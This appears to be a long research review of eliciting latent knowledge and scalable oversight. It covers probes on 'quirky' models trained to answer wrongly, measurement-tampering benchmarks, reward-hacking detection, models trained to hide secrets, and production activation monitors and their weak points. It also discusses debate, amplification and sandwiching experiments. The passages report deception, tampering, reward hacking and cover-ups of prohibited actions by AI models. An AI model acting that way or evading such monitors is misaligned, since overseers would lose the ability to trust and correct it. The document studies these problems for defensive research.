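CCS had mostly been tested on models that were meant to answer correctly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) set up a test closer to ELK, using models that can give wrong answers despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. They fine-tuned eight existing models separately on each of twelve sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78.

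The main experiment trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions, for which a developer might trust the labels, and tested them on Bob's hardest. Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They then calculated how much of the gap between Bob and Alice each probe recovered:

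$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{Alice}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}}$$

A probe trained on Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79.

| Probe | Trained on | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs | Alice's easy questions, with answers | 75% |
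| Difference between average activations, on pairs | Alice's easy questions, with answers | 72% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions, without answers | 54% |
| PCA on pairs | Alice's easy questions, without answers | 54% |
| PCA on pairs | All questions, without answers | 36% |
| CCS | All questions, without answers | 15% |

When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89%. These numbers are encouraging because the probes had never seen a prompt in which the model gave wrong answers. The bottom rows show that CCS did much worse when it learned from hard questions nobody had labelled, although being able to use such questions is the main attraction of a method like CCS.

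A language model processes text through a series of layers. Probes on the middle layers tended to match the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's upcoming output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that was nearly as informative as the best one on the training questions.

The quirky models are an easy case in one important respect, because they learned the facts in their original training and a light fine-tuning then added a simple mistake. A model trained for a long time to please its raters might not keep such a separate record of the truth. In a small sign of this, the best method recovered 69% of the gap instead of 76% when the researchers adjusted all of a model's weights rather than adding a small set of new ones.

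### The vault as a Python program

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned ARC's diamond into code. Measurement tampering means interfering with several measurements at once so that an outcome looks good when it isn't. In one of their four datasets, a short Python program puts a Diamond object in a list called a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" then each run a few commands, and three measurements follow:

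- whether the shiniest object in the vault is as shiny as a diamond,
- whether the hardest object is as hard as a diamond,
- whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

In one example, the robber removes the diamond but a rock of the same hardness remains. The protector has rewritten the other two measurements so that they always give the expected result. All three measurements are positive even though the vault contains no diamond.

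The model first learns to predict the measurements. The task is then to turn it into a classifier that distinguishes real diamonds from fakes, without labels for the difficult cases. The data consists of 5,000 trusted examples, with no tampering, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fakes and 40% are real diamonds with all measurements positive. A simple method would learn to predict whether the measurements are positive, which works perfectly on the trusted examples.

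Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. Training on the true labels made the diamond task easy, so the model could represent the difference, but that difference was hard to find without the labels.

The datasets have the structure of ELK but don't include an AI system that tampers. The researchers wrote the tampering themselves, using 76 handmade templates for the difficult cases. Another dataset consists of stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI with a profit target, and some of the stories describe plans to deceive an auditor. The correct answer for each story is GPT-4's opinion on whether the target would be met.

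*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied reward hacking by AI models instead of the invented tampering used in earlier experiments. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies the hacking and built probes to detect it in real time. If such probes learn from hacks that people have recognised, it is unclear how well they would work on hacks that nobody would recognise.

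### Detecting an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection only has to warn people when a model produces an output for an unusual reason, so that they can choose not to trust that output.

Mallen and colleagues tried a simple version on the quirky models. For each question, they collected the probe outputs from every layer into a list of numbers, x. They then measured how far x lay from the average μ of Alice's easy questions, allowing for how much the numbers normally vary and move together (Σ):

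$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

This measure, called the Mahalanobis distance, separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95, and almost perfectly for multiplication and subtraction. The data used to fit the detector included no examples of Bob.

However, Bob's prompts also contain the name "Bob", and an anomaly detector might react to the name rather than the false answers. Three datasets help to separate these explanations, because fine-tuning barely changed the model's behaviour on them. With the best type of probe, the AUROC on these three was between 0.75 and 0.90. This is lower than on the other datasets, so the detector seems to respond to the wrong answers, but it is well above 0.5, so the detector probably responds to harmless differences too. Testing it on a third character who answers correctly would have been a useful control.

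A real monitor would encounter many harmless differences. Mallen and colleagues note that choosing a threshold could be difficult, because a hard question answered honestly may also look unusual next to easy ones. ARC also wanted to base its warnings on an explanation of the model's behaviour, which a statistical distance doesn't provide. The EleutherAI result is therefore good evidence for anomaly detection but provides little evidence about the mechanistic part.

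### The 2026 stress test

All of these methods did best on tidy data. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., February 2026) tested methods on data with faults that a developer would probably meet in practice. It compared methods that use no labels, such as CCS and PCA, with easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a probe is trained on labelled easy questions and then applied to hard ones. The easy questions were about which of two things is larger. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, before any post-training.

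The researchers first tested features more prominent than truth. They took a set of school mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and altered one of the two solutions at random. Adding a character who agreed with a solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. A plausible reason is that the model represents agreement much more strongly than grammar.

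One test used a collection of statements by politicians and other public figures, which needed no additions because they already have a political leaning. The prompt asked whether each statement was true, but nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. A similar test asked whether online comments contained sexual content, and most methods' answers matched the comment's toxicity at least as well as its sexual content. The wording of the question did little to steer the methods towards the right feature.

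Their second test concerned imbalanced data. Someone looking for malicious code will have many harmless examples and few or no malicious ones, and won't know the proportion. The test used sequences of computer commands, and 50%, 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. At 99% and 100%, no method that learned from these examples exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which did not use these training examples, reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

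On the mathematics problems, training only on correct solutions made CCS and PCA much worse, as expected, but training only on incorrect solutions did no harm and sometimes helped. If every statement ending in "Yes" is false, subtracting the average of the "Yes" texts should remove the information about truth along with the word. The researchers could not explain why it didn't.

The last test mixed mathematics with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. Equal confidence on both would give 50%. Some methods were good at the mathematics, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none of those that worked without proper labels reached 60% on this measure. According to the team's post about the study, *3 Challenges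 and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), one method marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. They combined many probes, hoping that at least some tracked truth, and they trained probes on labelled easy questions and unlabelled hard ones together. Both remedies helped in some cases, but no technique was reliable on all three challenges. An ensemble of PCA probes, for example, avoided the political leaning of the public statements but failed on the online comments.

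The study left out methods that fine-tune the whole model, and its models were small by 2026 standards. Its mixture of mathematics and politics was also artificial enough that some methods just learned to tell the two subjects apart. But the failures could be spotted because people can answer the questions used in the study. If they couldn't, a probe that tracked political leaning would give confident results and nobody would notice the error. Canavan and colleagues call these silent failures, and their example is a monitor meant to catch AI systems that break the law in ways people would miss.

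The same caution applies to high scores from newer methods. *MechELK* (2026) locates parts of a network that seem to carry knowledge, then intervenes on them to rule out correlations. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive, but counting those cases requires knowing which answers are wrong.

### Secrets planted for an auditor to find

Other researchers give a model a secret and test whether an investigator can discover it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt. They could recover it either by talking with the model or by using tools that read its activations.

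In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three families of models that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One model, for example, tailors its replies to a female user but denies knowing the user's gender. With the most effective techniques, the researchers wrote the first few words of the model's answer and let it continue, without examining its internals. The continuation often revealed the secret.

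This is a reason not to assume that eliciting latent knowledge requires new tools for looking inside a model. But the result may also reflect how shallowly the secrets were hidden. A few rounds of fine-tuning had taught the models to deny something they would otherwise say freely, and a different opening was enough to get around that. In ARC's vault example, the predictor has never described the theft in words, so such a prompt might have nothing to elicit.

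### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6. These describe an activation in free-form text, whereas a probe tests for one property chosen in advance. One model (the "verbalizer") writes the description, and another (the "reconstructor") recovers the activation from it. Both start as copies of the model under study, and reinforcement learning trains them together.

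Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. They could reveal, for example, a user's gender or occupation when the model had inferred it from context. The team also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

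According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), LatentQA and Activation Oracles train a separate decoder to interpret a model's activations. The paper's own method trains a second persona inside the model, which can draw on the model's internal state directly. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

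Developers have a practical reason to want such tools. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic has also had to investigate cases where its models tried to cover up prohibited actions, and the investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating activations into text. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. OpenAI uses simpler tools, activation probes, as the first layer of the internal monitoring described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), followed by a reviewing model, AI investigators and people. Reading activations has therefore reached production use, while debate and iterated amplification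 with a human overseer have not.

### How close this comes to ELK

ARC asked for a reporter that would answer a particular question honestly even when nobody could check the answer. None of these tools does that. A description of an activation, for example, can mention something else and leave out the theft.

The verbalizer can also be wrong in a way ARC anticipated. Rewarding it for helping a reconstructor is very close to the most popular idea in the 2022 prize contest, and ARC's objection about hidden information applies here too. Because the verbalizer and reconstructor start as the same model, they could both come to use words in a way that a human reader would misunderstand.

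In the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic corroborated the descriptions with independent methods. This treats the text as a lead to investigate, which is a sensible way to use an unreliable tool. It works as long as people can understand the other evidence, but ARC worried about cases in which they can't.

The experiments weaken one reason for pessimism, ARC's fear that a model's concepts might be hard to translate into ours. In the quirky models and the Python vaults, a fairly simple classifier could find the truth if it had the right labels. The 2026 impossibility theorem does not rule out such methods. But the experiments all tested facts that people understand, in models less capable than their overseers. It is still unknown whether knowledge beyond human understanding would be as easy to find, and a developer that relied on these tools to find it would have no labels to test whether they worked.

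## Did missing code hold the proposals back?

Research on reading activations grew quickly after 2022, and almost anyone with an open model and some programming experience could join in. Someone who wanted to train debaters had to build far more, including prompts for each role, a judge, a reward and a training procedure that keeps two players balanced. Papers rarely describe all of this. If a rebuilt version fails, its builder can't easily tell whether the method or the new code is at fault. On this view, a proposal without working code can remain unimplemented even if it is sound, because too few people try it to find and fix its early problems.

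### Code, citations and replication in machine learning

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, searched 55,377 papers published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025 for links to code, and used a language model to check what each repository contained. On average, papers with code had more than twice as many citations as papers without it.

Other studies also link shared code to more citations. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (2023) found that the most cited 1% of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, consistently came with code. *Code Replicability in Computer Graphics* (2020) reports a median of 67 citations for papers from 2014 that shared code and 43 for those that didn't. Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, modelled citations year by year instead of comparing totals, and found that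 machine learning papers with code were cited at a higher rate.

None of this shows that publishing code causes uptake, because authors are more likely to publish code for their most promising work, and well-known groups get cited whether or not they publish it. *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019) found that medical imaging papers using public data had 60.8% more citations a year than those using only private data, but could not control for the authors' reputations.

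Citations are also a poor measure of code reuse. Hicsonmez and colleagues measured reuse more directly by counting how often repositories acknowledged earlier ones. The most acknowledged 20% of repositories received 81.5% of all acknowledgements, so a typical release probably leads to little further work.

The strongest evidence against the missing-code explanation comes from *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), in which Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without looking at the original code. Raff counted an attempt as successful if at least 75% of the paper's claims held up, and succeeded with 63.5% of the papers. Whether the authors had released code made no significant difference (p = 0.213). The paper's readability was the best predictor of success.

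For 50 papers, Raff also wrote to the authors. The reimplementation worked in 22 of the 26 cases where they replied and 1 of the 24 where they didn't. Help from authors may therefore matter more than their code, although authors may be more willing to answer questions about methods that work.

So a determined reader can often rebuild a method from the paper, but few make the effort. A reproducibility challenge at NeurIPS in 2019 drew 173 submissions, while the conference had accepted 1,427 papers. Raff also failed to reproduce any paper that needed a computing cluster, which suggests that methods that involve training large models may be hard to reproduce too.

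Outsiders are less likely to get code for that kind of work. In the computer graphics study, 31.3% of papers with an author from industry came with code or a runnable program, compared with 45.4% of purely academic papers. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of papers with training code also fell, from about 45% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, at the four conferences held in both years. The share with either training or test code hardly changed.

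### What the researchers released

| Work | What they released | Visible reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, debate (2018) | A website for playing the pixel game | Two later projects based on the digit experiment |
| Christiano and colleagues, iterated amplification (2018) | Unsupported code; others had a usable version by 2020 | One unfinished study of overseer errors |
| The ELK report (2021) | No code, because there was no algorithm | 197 written proposals in the prize contest |
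| Burns and colleagues, contrast-consistent search (2022) | Research code with bugs, in 2022 | Several critiques and extensions, and a software package |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) | Code, debate transcripts and human judgements, in 2024 | A student replication; training data for the next project in this table |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) | Training code, in 2024 | Neither of the main 2026 debate training projects used its training method |
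| Debate training with Qwen3-30B (2026) | A repository with the full prompts, and sample transcripts, in 2026 | Too recent to judge |
| Kenton and colleagues, debate training (2026) | A paper; the dataset and training algorithm are proprietary | Outsiders cannot rerun it |
| Canavan and colleagues, stress test of probes (2026) | Code, in 2026 | Too recent to judge |

If missing code were the main obstacle, the works with the best code should have the most follow-up. Iterated amplification and contrast-consistent search (CCS) don't fit this pattern.

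Christiano and Shlegeris published their code for iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) with a warning not to expect it to run. They neither intended it for reproducing their results nor planned to maintain it. William Saunders and another programmer later got it working, and *Usable implementation of IDA available* announced that people could run the new version with almost no changes. A short test on the permutation task took about a minute on an ordinary computer.

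The other programmer then used the code to study how an overseer's mistakes affect training, and planned to move from imitation to reinforcement learning and write a paper. Despite having usable code, with funding and advice from Christiano, the method's inventor, the programmer finished only some reports on early experiments before leaving alignment research in 2020.

The first release of the CCS code was also faulty. According to an unsigned list, *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, the command in the instructions didn't work, and the probe lacked the step that turns its output into a probability. The code also scaled the activations differently than the paper described.

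Researchers worked on CCS anyway. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky (2023) tried to improve it on models that generate text word by word, where it had performed poorly. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* re-examined the original results, with two of the original researchers answering questions. Farquhar and colleagues then showed that CCS can find features other than truth. Canavan and colleagues still used it as a standard comparison in 2026.

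In *CCS-Lib*, Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) describe a package that makes CCS easier to run and compare with other probes. They complain that most available code demonstrates a paper's results but isn't convenient for other researchers to use. The package's contributors include Mallen and Roger, who also worked on the quirky models and the Python vaults. The original CCS repository had 283 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on SourcePulse's *discovering_latent_knowledge* page, though Hicsonmez and colleagues warn that repositories with no code can have thousands.

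CCS probably spread despite the bugs in its code because it is easy to reimplement, and the person who listed the bugs had already written another version. Iterated amplification needs an overseer as well as code, and better code would not have provided one for interesting questions.

### Repeating a debate experiment for $60

A good code release can help a lot. UCL DARK, a research group at University College London, published one for the 2024 study of more persuasive debaters. The repository, *LLM Debate*, has installation instructions and a script that runs a small version of the experiment.

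In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran that script as a project for an online course on AI alignment. GPT-4 Turbo played every role on 40 questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Fleming left out the original study's step of selecting the most persuasive of several possible arguments. The run took about four hours and cost about $60.

| What the judge had | Right answers out of 40 |
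|---|---|
| No help | 16 |
| A consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 13 |
| A consultant arguing for the right answer | 39 |
| A debate | 33 |
| A debate in which the judge could ask questions | 30 |
| The story itself | 34 |

The two consultancy results average 65%, compared with 82.5% for debate. (Fleming gives the consultancy average as 57.5%, which doesn't match the counts.) With 40 questions, the debate score has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the gain over no help is clear, but the difference between the two kinds of debate could easily be chance. Because Fleming used the original program and the same source of questions, the result is good evidence that the published effect is repeatable, but it provides little evidence about whether debate works on other tasks.

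Fleming had also wanted to use a Llama base model, which has had no fine-tuning that might make it honest. This would have addressed a limitation of the original study. Fleming couldn't get the modified code to work in time, even though John Hughes, one of the original researchers, answered many technical questions. The script made the experiment easy to repeat, but modifying the script still took engineering skill.

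Other researchers got more from the project's data. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the NYU team trained its judge partly on the released human judgements. It also trained its debaters partly on the released GPT-4 debates before training them against each other, and based its prompts on the project's earlier ones. Without this material, the team would have had to collect much more data itself.

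Arnesen, Rein and Michael wrote that they hoped open models and code would support research outside the major laboratories. But their own project depended partly on one of those laboratories, because its judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service.

### Access to training

Fleming's replication involved no training. Training debaters takes computing power and software as well as a description of the game, and outsiders lack access to both the computing power and the software used in the most advanced run. Kenton and colleagues used proprietary mathematics problems and a proprietary reinforcement learning algorithm. The judge is publicly available, but the model they trained came from an intermediate stage of Gemini's development. Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that companies often withhold code and data for legal or competitive reasons.

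An outsider can still build a similar game from the published rules, word limits and prompts, but nobody outside Google DeepMind can repeat the experiment with one thing changed. Running it on easier problems, or with shorter private reasoning, could show why its results on judge hacking differ from those of the Qwen3-30B project.

The Qwen3-30B project shows what outsiders can afford. The team used a hosted training service, which meant it did not have to manage its own hardware. Each training step ran eight debates on each of 64 problems, or 512 in total. At the service's prices, the cost per step was roughly:

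| Type of processing | Tokens per step | Price per million tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the debate so far | 5 million | $0.12 | $0.60 |
| Writing | 2 million | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Updating the model | 4 million | $0.36 | $1.44 |

The team rounded this to $2.50, or about $250 for a run of 100 steps. Comparing four versions of the game, with three runs of each, would cost about $3,000. A larger or newer model could easily cost ten times as much. The team's first estimates were too low by about a factor of ten because they left out the repeated debates on each problem.

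A funded research group can afford $3,000, but many students can't, and finding good rules for debate will take many such comparisons. Cost may be one reason the team's published results come from a single random seed. Harder problems need longer reasoning than the team allowed, which would raise the cost. The team has since left the hosted service to make its training cheaper and faster, so it now has to do more of the engineering itself.

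### How much of the gap this explains

Missing code hardly held ELK back. At first there was no algorithm to release, and once CCS gave researchers something to run, they continued despite faulty code. The lack of a usable version may have delayed work on iterated amplification by up to two years, but little further work followed once one appeared.

Missing code explains the lack of progress best in the case of debate training. Researchers outside the large companies had ideas for better debate rules but few ways to test them, and those who did train debaters relied on borrowed transcripts or hosted services. If training debaters had been easier, they might have found problems such as critics hacking the judge years earlier. The models of the time would still have limited them, since even GPT-4 argued poorly in the 2023 experiments.

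AI coding should by now have made missing code less of an obstacle. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite Paper2Code, a 2025 system of language model agents that writes code from a paper alone and replicates about 45% of a benchmark's results. Newer models are much better at programming. Debate experiments did multiply in 2026, as would be expected if missing code had held them back. But the models also became better debaters and judges over the same period, which could have caused the increase by itself. Work on iterated amplification with a human overseer did not increase comparably, although AI can write the code for that too.

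Missing public code is least convincing as an explanation for the lack of production use. Debate and iterated amplification came from OpenAI employees, and the company had their code from the start. Google DeepMind has its own working system for debate training. Neither company needed a public repository to use these methods on the models it releases. OpenAI's code reviewer reached production without outsiders rebuilding it first.

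## Did missing test tasks hold the proposals back?

Scalable oversight is meant for tasks whose answers nobody can check, but researchers need tasks with known answers to test whether it works. When the answers are known, developers can train on them directly, as in RLVR, and don't need debate or amplification.

Researchers can partly avoid this dilemma by hiding the answers during training and using them only to score the results, as Kenton and colleagues did with competition mathematics. They must then assume that a method that works on mathematics would also work on tasks where no answers exist. How reasonable this assumption is depends on how they made a task with known answers hard to oversee.

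### Weakening the overseer

Researchers usually make up for missing test tasks by handicapping the overseer. In the QuALITY experiments, for example, the judge couldn't read the story. This probably made debate look more effective than it is, because a single quotation could often supply the information the judge lacked.

Using a weaker model as the judge avoids this problem, because the judge sees everything but understands less of it. But the result depends on the judge's habits, and if the judge mostly defers to the critic, the experiment mainly measures how good the critic is. The judges that Elasky and colleagues tested came from the same model family as the critics. In the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that defeat the critic are probably harder, which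 explains some of the drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly accepted the critic's opinion without scrutiny, even though its prompt told it to check the solution itself.

Experiments with weak judges may also test the wrong thing. The team that trained Qwen3-30B with debate now thinks developers might use their most capable models as judges. The important gap would then be between those models and the people who check them, and using a small model as the judge doesn't reproduce that gap very well.

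### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a more natural gap between what a model knows and what the people using it know. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy and co-wrote the ELK report, started from the example of health advice. GPT-3 was trained on far more text about illness than a typical Reddit user has read, but when someone asked it about symptoms, it tended to imitate a random person on the internet. Cotra asked how people who know less than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had.

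Cotra suggested choosing a task on which a model is better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. The less capable group tries to train the model, without help from the experts, to do as well as it would under the experts' supervision. The experts then judge whether this worked. In one of Cotra's examples, people who can't program supervise a model that writes short functions. In another, people who speak only one of two languages supervise a model that translates between them.

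Cotra specifically wanted fuzzy tasks. Go didn't qualify, because a program can determine the winner. Most work on self-driving cars didn't qualify either. She also warned that the models of 2021 might be too weak to help their supervisors much.

Nobody had tested the proposal before Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version at Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). In the full design, non-experts work on the model until they are convinced it is reliable, and experts check it only after that. The researchers then improve the oversight method and repeat the process until non-experts succeed on their first attempt. In the simplified version, participants could talk to the model but not train it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts.

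The experiment used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, and QuALITY, a set of questions about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY story. They answered 100 questions with a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, then a different 100 without it.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
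|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts (MMLU) or readers without a time limit (QuALITY) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone. Participants learned to trust the model's facts more than its long chains of reasoning. On MMLU questions, some participants asked about each answer option separately and restarted the conversation in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself.

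The result for confidence was less encouraging. The group's vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. Someone supervising a model on a task without an answer key would have only this confidence to judge an answer by, and would be wrong about one time in five when it was highest.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to find a suitable task. Bowman and colleagues recruited five people for each of two question sets, MMLU and QuALITY, and excluded one person from each group's results for doing better alone than the model did. The person excluded from the MMLU group scored 84% without help, and the one excluded from the QuALITY group scored 89%. Including them would have broken the assumption that participants know less than the model, but excluding them made it harder to notice people whom the model doesn't help.

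Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer wouldn't. The multiple-choice questions made scoring easy but removed the fuzziness that Cotra had wanted. The study is good evidence that suitable tasks existed in 2022, but it did not test any of the 2018 proposals. Bowman and colleagues said they were eager to see others try debate and recursive reward modelling in this way. They thought debate would fit especially well, because a debater arguing for a wrong answer deliberately misleads the participants, even if the model is normally honest.

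*A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) counts weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a small model's imperfect labels train a larger one, among the methods tested by sandwiching. This is a loose use of the term, since the small model takes the place of the non-experts. Using a small model is much cheaper than hiring people, but the results again depend on how a particular model behaves.

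Sandwiching also requires experts who are better than the model at the task, so fewer tasks qualify as models improve.

### A prize for tasks

Ought's early experiments had left it unsure which tasks to use. In April 2022 it announced the *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, which offered the public $200 to $2,000 for each task accepted into a dataset. The tasks had to be parts of alignment research that an AI system might do. Leike and Christiano believed that AI could substantially speed up alignment research, but Yudkowsky did not, and Ought hoped that concrete examples would help settle the question. The tasks would also guide the development of Elicit.

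Each entry needed a description of the user's situation, the kind of input and output, and 2 to 20 worked examples. In one of Ought's own examples, a researcher asks an AI system for a new approach to ELK and then asks how that approach could fail. The system was not allowed to see the results of ARC's prize contest.

People submitted tasks as comments, including finding hidden mistakes in old alignment writing and predicting why Yudkowsky would think an approach was doomed. Writing good examples was hard. One contributor, whose task was to identify the background knowledge a paper requires, found writing the examples "really difficult" and was unhappy with the results. Another proposed rating how useful a paper would be for solving a given problem, but had to make up the ratings.

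Describing a fuzzy task is also much easier than scoring it. Ought provided a sample answer to its ELK question, but a completely different answer could be just as good, so someone would have to judge each answer. Ought said the dataset was meant to specify tasks, not to train models directly.

The deadline was 31 May. Ought later thanked the entrants and said it would review the entries and write a summary. LessWrong's topic page *Ought* lists the announcement and one later post by the organisation, from September 2022, but no summary of the results. Ought may have paid the winners privately, but the main debate experiments of 2026 used mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and reading questions instead.

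Earlier that year, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received 197 proposals for solving ELK. ARC's prizes were about ten times larger, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it fits the idea that proposing solutions attracts more people than building tests for them. That may be part of why tests are scarce.

### Wrong labels and full marks

By 2026 many more benchmarks existed, but few suited debate. Elasky and colleagues kept five datasets and dropped seven. They dropped three (BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math) because too many answers were wrongly marked as correct or incorrect. On the other four (ZebraLogic, the first ARC-AGI, Knights and Knaves, and HumanEval+), their models already scored about as high as the accuracy of the labels allowed. One of the five they kept, a set of olympiad problems, also had faulty labels that they had to improve first.

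Wrong labels are especially damaging here because if a critic finds a real error in a solution that the dataset marks as correct, the experiment counts that as a mistake by the critic. As critics improve, wrong labels will account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

A task that models already do well has a different problem. Suppose that a form of oversight removes 40% of a judge's errors, and that researchers compare the judge with and without it on separate sets of 400 questions. If *a* and *b* are the two accuracies and *n* is the number of questions in each set, the standard error of the difference is

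$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a) + b(1-b)}{n}}$$

| Accuracy without oversight | Accuracy with oversight | Gain | Standard error | Gain divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76% | 16 points | 3.2 points | 4.9 |
| 95% | 97% | 2 points | 1.4 points | 1.4 |

The oversight is equally good in both rows, but in the second row the gain could easily be chance. Making it as clear as in the first row would take about 4,600 questions per set. The logic puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used came to only about 120. (Testing both conditions on the same questions, as they did, reduces the noise somewhat.)

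Wrong labels make this worse by lowering the score a perfect judge would get. If 4% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 96%, so a judge that scores 95% has almost no room to improve its score.

The Qwen3-30B team had a version of this problem, even though it kept only the two hardest of the five levels in MATH. A judge as strong as the debaters could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start. Accuracy then rose about equally with and without a critic, so the comparison provided little evidence about debate.

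The team asked its readers for better datasets, with a meaningful measure of quality that is easy to score and room for large open models to improve. It preferred short debates, because long ones are expensive. It explained that such datasets are hard to find because developers have already trained their models to do well on many of them. An answer key makes a task useful for testing oversight, but also for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), so good test tasks tend to become less useful as developers train on them.

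### Replacing the answer key

Kenton and colleagues propose having a more capable model score fuzzy tasks. This is sandwiching with models instead of people, where a small judge takes the place of the non-experts and the stronger model replaces the experts. It would cost little and could cover research plans or the quality of an essay.

The small judge and the stronger scoring model may share weaknesses. If a generator learns to fool the judge with an authoritative tone, and the stronger model also rewards that tone, both scores will rise and the experiment will look like a success. Using a scoring model from a different developer should help, and so would having experts rate a sample of the outputs. Researchers could still use the model's scores to compare methods if its disagreements with the experts were mostly random, but not if it consistently overrated persuasive answers.

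Forecasting questions can be scored once the outcome is known. Two models could argue about whether a bill will pass by June, and the researchers would only have to wait. Because nobody can check the answer during the debate, forecasting is closer to the intended use of debate than a mathematics problem is. The Qwen3-30B team also points out that models can't overfit to the real outcomes, as they could if they trained on them, because the judge's verdicts supply the reward and the outcomes are used only for scoring.

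However, luck makes forecasting scores noisy. Suppose each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, and one judge says 70% while another says 60%. The better judge's average squared error is lower by only 0.01, and that difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 separate questions. Researchers would therefore need hundreds of questions that resolve soon and don't all depend on the same few events.

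A related option is to use research tasks and score them later. Debaters could argue about which of two experiments will produce the larger effect, and researchers could then run both. A quicker version uses finished research that the model hasn't seen. Ought's rule about the ELK contest would have allowed this, because researchers could compare an AI system's criticisms with the counterexamples that ARC published. However, keeping results out of a model's training data is difficult, and running new experiments is slow. This approach also covers only plans that someone carries out, so it can't show whether a rejected plan would have been better.

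Elasky and colleagues intend to work next on fuzzier tasks that resemble parts of AI research, such as designing experiments and deciding on a research direction. They say they don't know whether their results will carry over. Working on these tasks seems to be the most useful next step, since researchers already want to automate them and at least some experiments produce results within days.

### Failures that stay hidden

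Even with better test tasks, a method could pass the tests and still fail in real use. Canavan and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks are likely to overstate the performance of methods that find answers without labels. Real uses may involve the distractions and imbalanced data that made these methods fail in the stress test, and without labels a developer would not notice the failure.

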